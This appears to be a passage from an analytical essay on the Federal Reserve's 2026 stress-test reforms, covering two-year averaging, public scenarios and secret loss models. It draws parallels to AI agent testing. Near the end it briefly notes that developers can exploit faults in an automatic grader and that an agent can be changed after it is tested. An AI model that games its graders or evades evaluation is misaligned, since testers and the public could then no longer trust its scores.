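The Fed's governors approved the final rules by six votes to one on 29 September 2026, with Barr again opposed (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, the Fed will seek comments on scenarios and models every year and average results over two years. Bao (鲍) adds, in the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, that the rules largely follow the 2025 proposals and that averaging starts in 2028. By then, both results in the average will come from models that have been through public comment.

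The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly fluctuations in requirements by about half. The averaging alone would halve the typical change if yearly results varied independently around a stable level. Each year the newest result replaces the older of the two in the average, so the requirement changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier.

Averaging doesn't require the Fed to publish anything, so the Fed could have made requirements more stable while keeping its models secret. Averaging also delays the response to new risks, since a bank that becomes riskier faces only half of the resulting increase in its requirement in the first year. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the averaging proposal, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

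Another change makes gaming harder without secrecy. Bao reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and that the larger loss will count. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion in one shock and $9 billion in the other. If the test used only the first shock, a temporary hedge that cut that loss to $2 billion would reduce the counted loss by $8 billion. With both shocks, the same hedge would reduce it by only $1 billion, because the $9 billion loss would then count. The bank could still hedge against both shocks, but that would cost more and protect it against a wider range of events.

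### What secrecy can protect in a stress test

The scenario needs to stay secret only until the date of the balance sheets used in the test has passed. Publishing a draft in October would have given banks more than two months to prepare for a test based on their 31 December balance sheets. As KPMG explains, the proposal moved the balance-sheet date to 30 September so that the scenario would still appear afterwards. The Fed can then publish the scenario for comment and still prevent most tuning to that particular scenario, but it can't prevent banks from guessing the next scenario from earlier ones.

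The Federal Reserve's framework for designing scenarios has been public since 2013, and anyone could see a gap in its coverage that keeping the models secret did not help to close. The Fed modelled its severe scenarios on past US recessions, in which inflation and interest rates typically fell. Many banks owned long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall and lose it when rates rise. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and by the end of that year American banks had unrealised losses of about $620 billion on their securities. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after selling bonds at a loss. It had not yet taken part in the Fed's test, but a recession scenario with falling rates would not have tested its main weakness.

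Publishing guides for more variables will make scenarios easier to predict, and Barr fears it will also make unusual risks harder to include. One solution is to separate the test's two purposes, setting capital requirements and finding weaknesses. The Fed has already run some exploratory scenarios that don't affect capital requirements. Bao cites Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, who wants to go further and stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. He would use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

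Secrecy matters most for the models. If a model underestimates the losses on a type of loan, a bank can exploit the error even if the scenario matches the next recession perfectly. The earlier limit on distribution-level tuning, the total variation distance between G and T, does not cover this case because it assumes that an item gets the same score in the test as in use. An AI tester has the same problem if a developer can find and exploit faults in an automatic grader.

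### How banks differ from AI agents

The Fed bases its main result on one hypothetical recession a year, so a bank that guesses its details correctly gains a large advantage. An AI tester can run hundreds of scenarios, enough to cover the full range of situations being tested, so it has less need to keep them secret.

A bank can also change its holdings back the day after the test. An AI developer can update an agent after release too, but a tester can store a copy of the version it tested and check whether customers are using the same one. The only equivalent check on a bank is to keep measuring its holdings throughout the year.

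The Fed can seldom compare its projections with a real crisis, and such comparisons can be ambiguous. In April 2020, US unemployment reached almost 15 per cent, well above the level in the scenarios, but large government payments to households and businesses helped keep loan losses low. Someone testing buying agents could compare simulated purchases with real ones every week, and would notice much sooner than the Fed if a published simulator had become misleading.

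Another difference is that banks are legally bound by capital requirements, while companies can ignore a voluntary AI benchmark. If governments make an AI test a condition for selling a product, developers may demand the right to examine the scoring rule, as banks did with stress tests.

The risk of a monoculture could apply to buying agents as well as banks. If most developers train their agents on one published market simulator, the same circumstances may lead all the agents to stop comparing prices. A group of sellers who discovered this could overcharge the customers of many companies at once, just as a fall in the price of one popular asset could weaken many banks.
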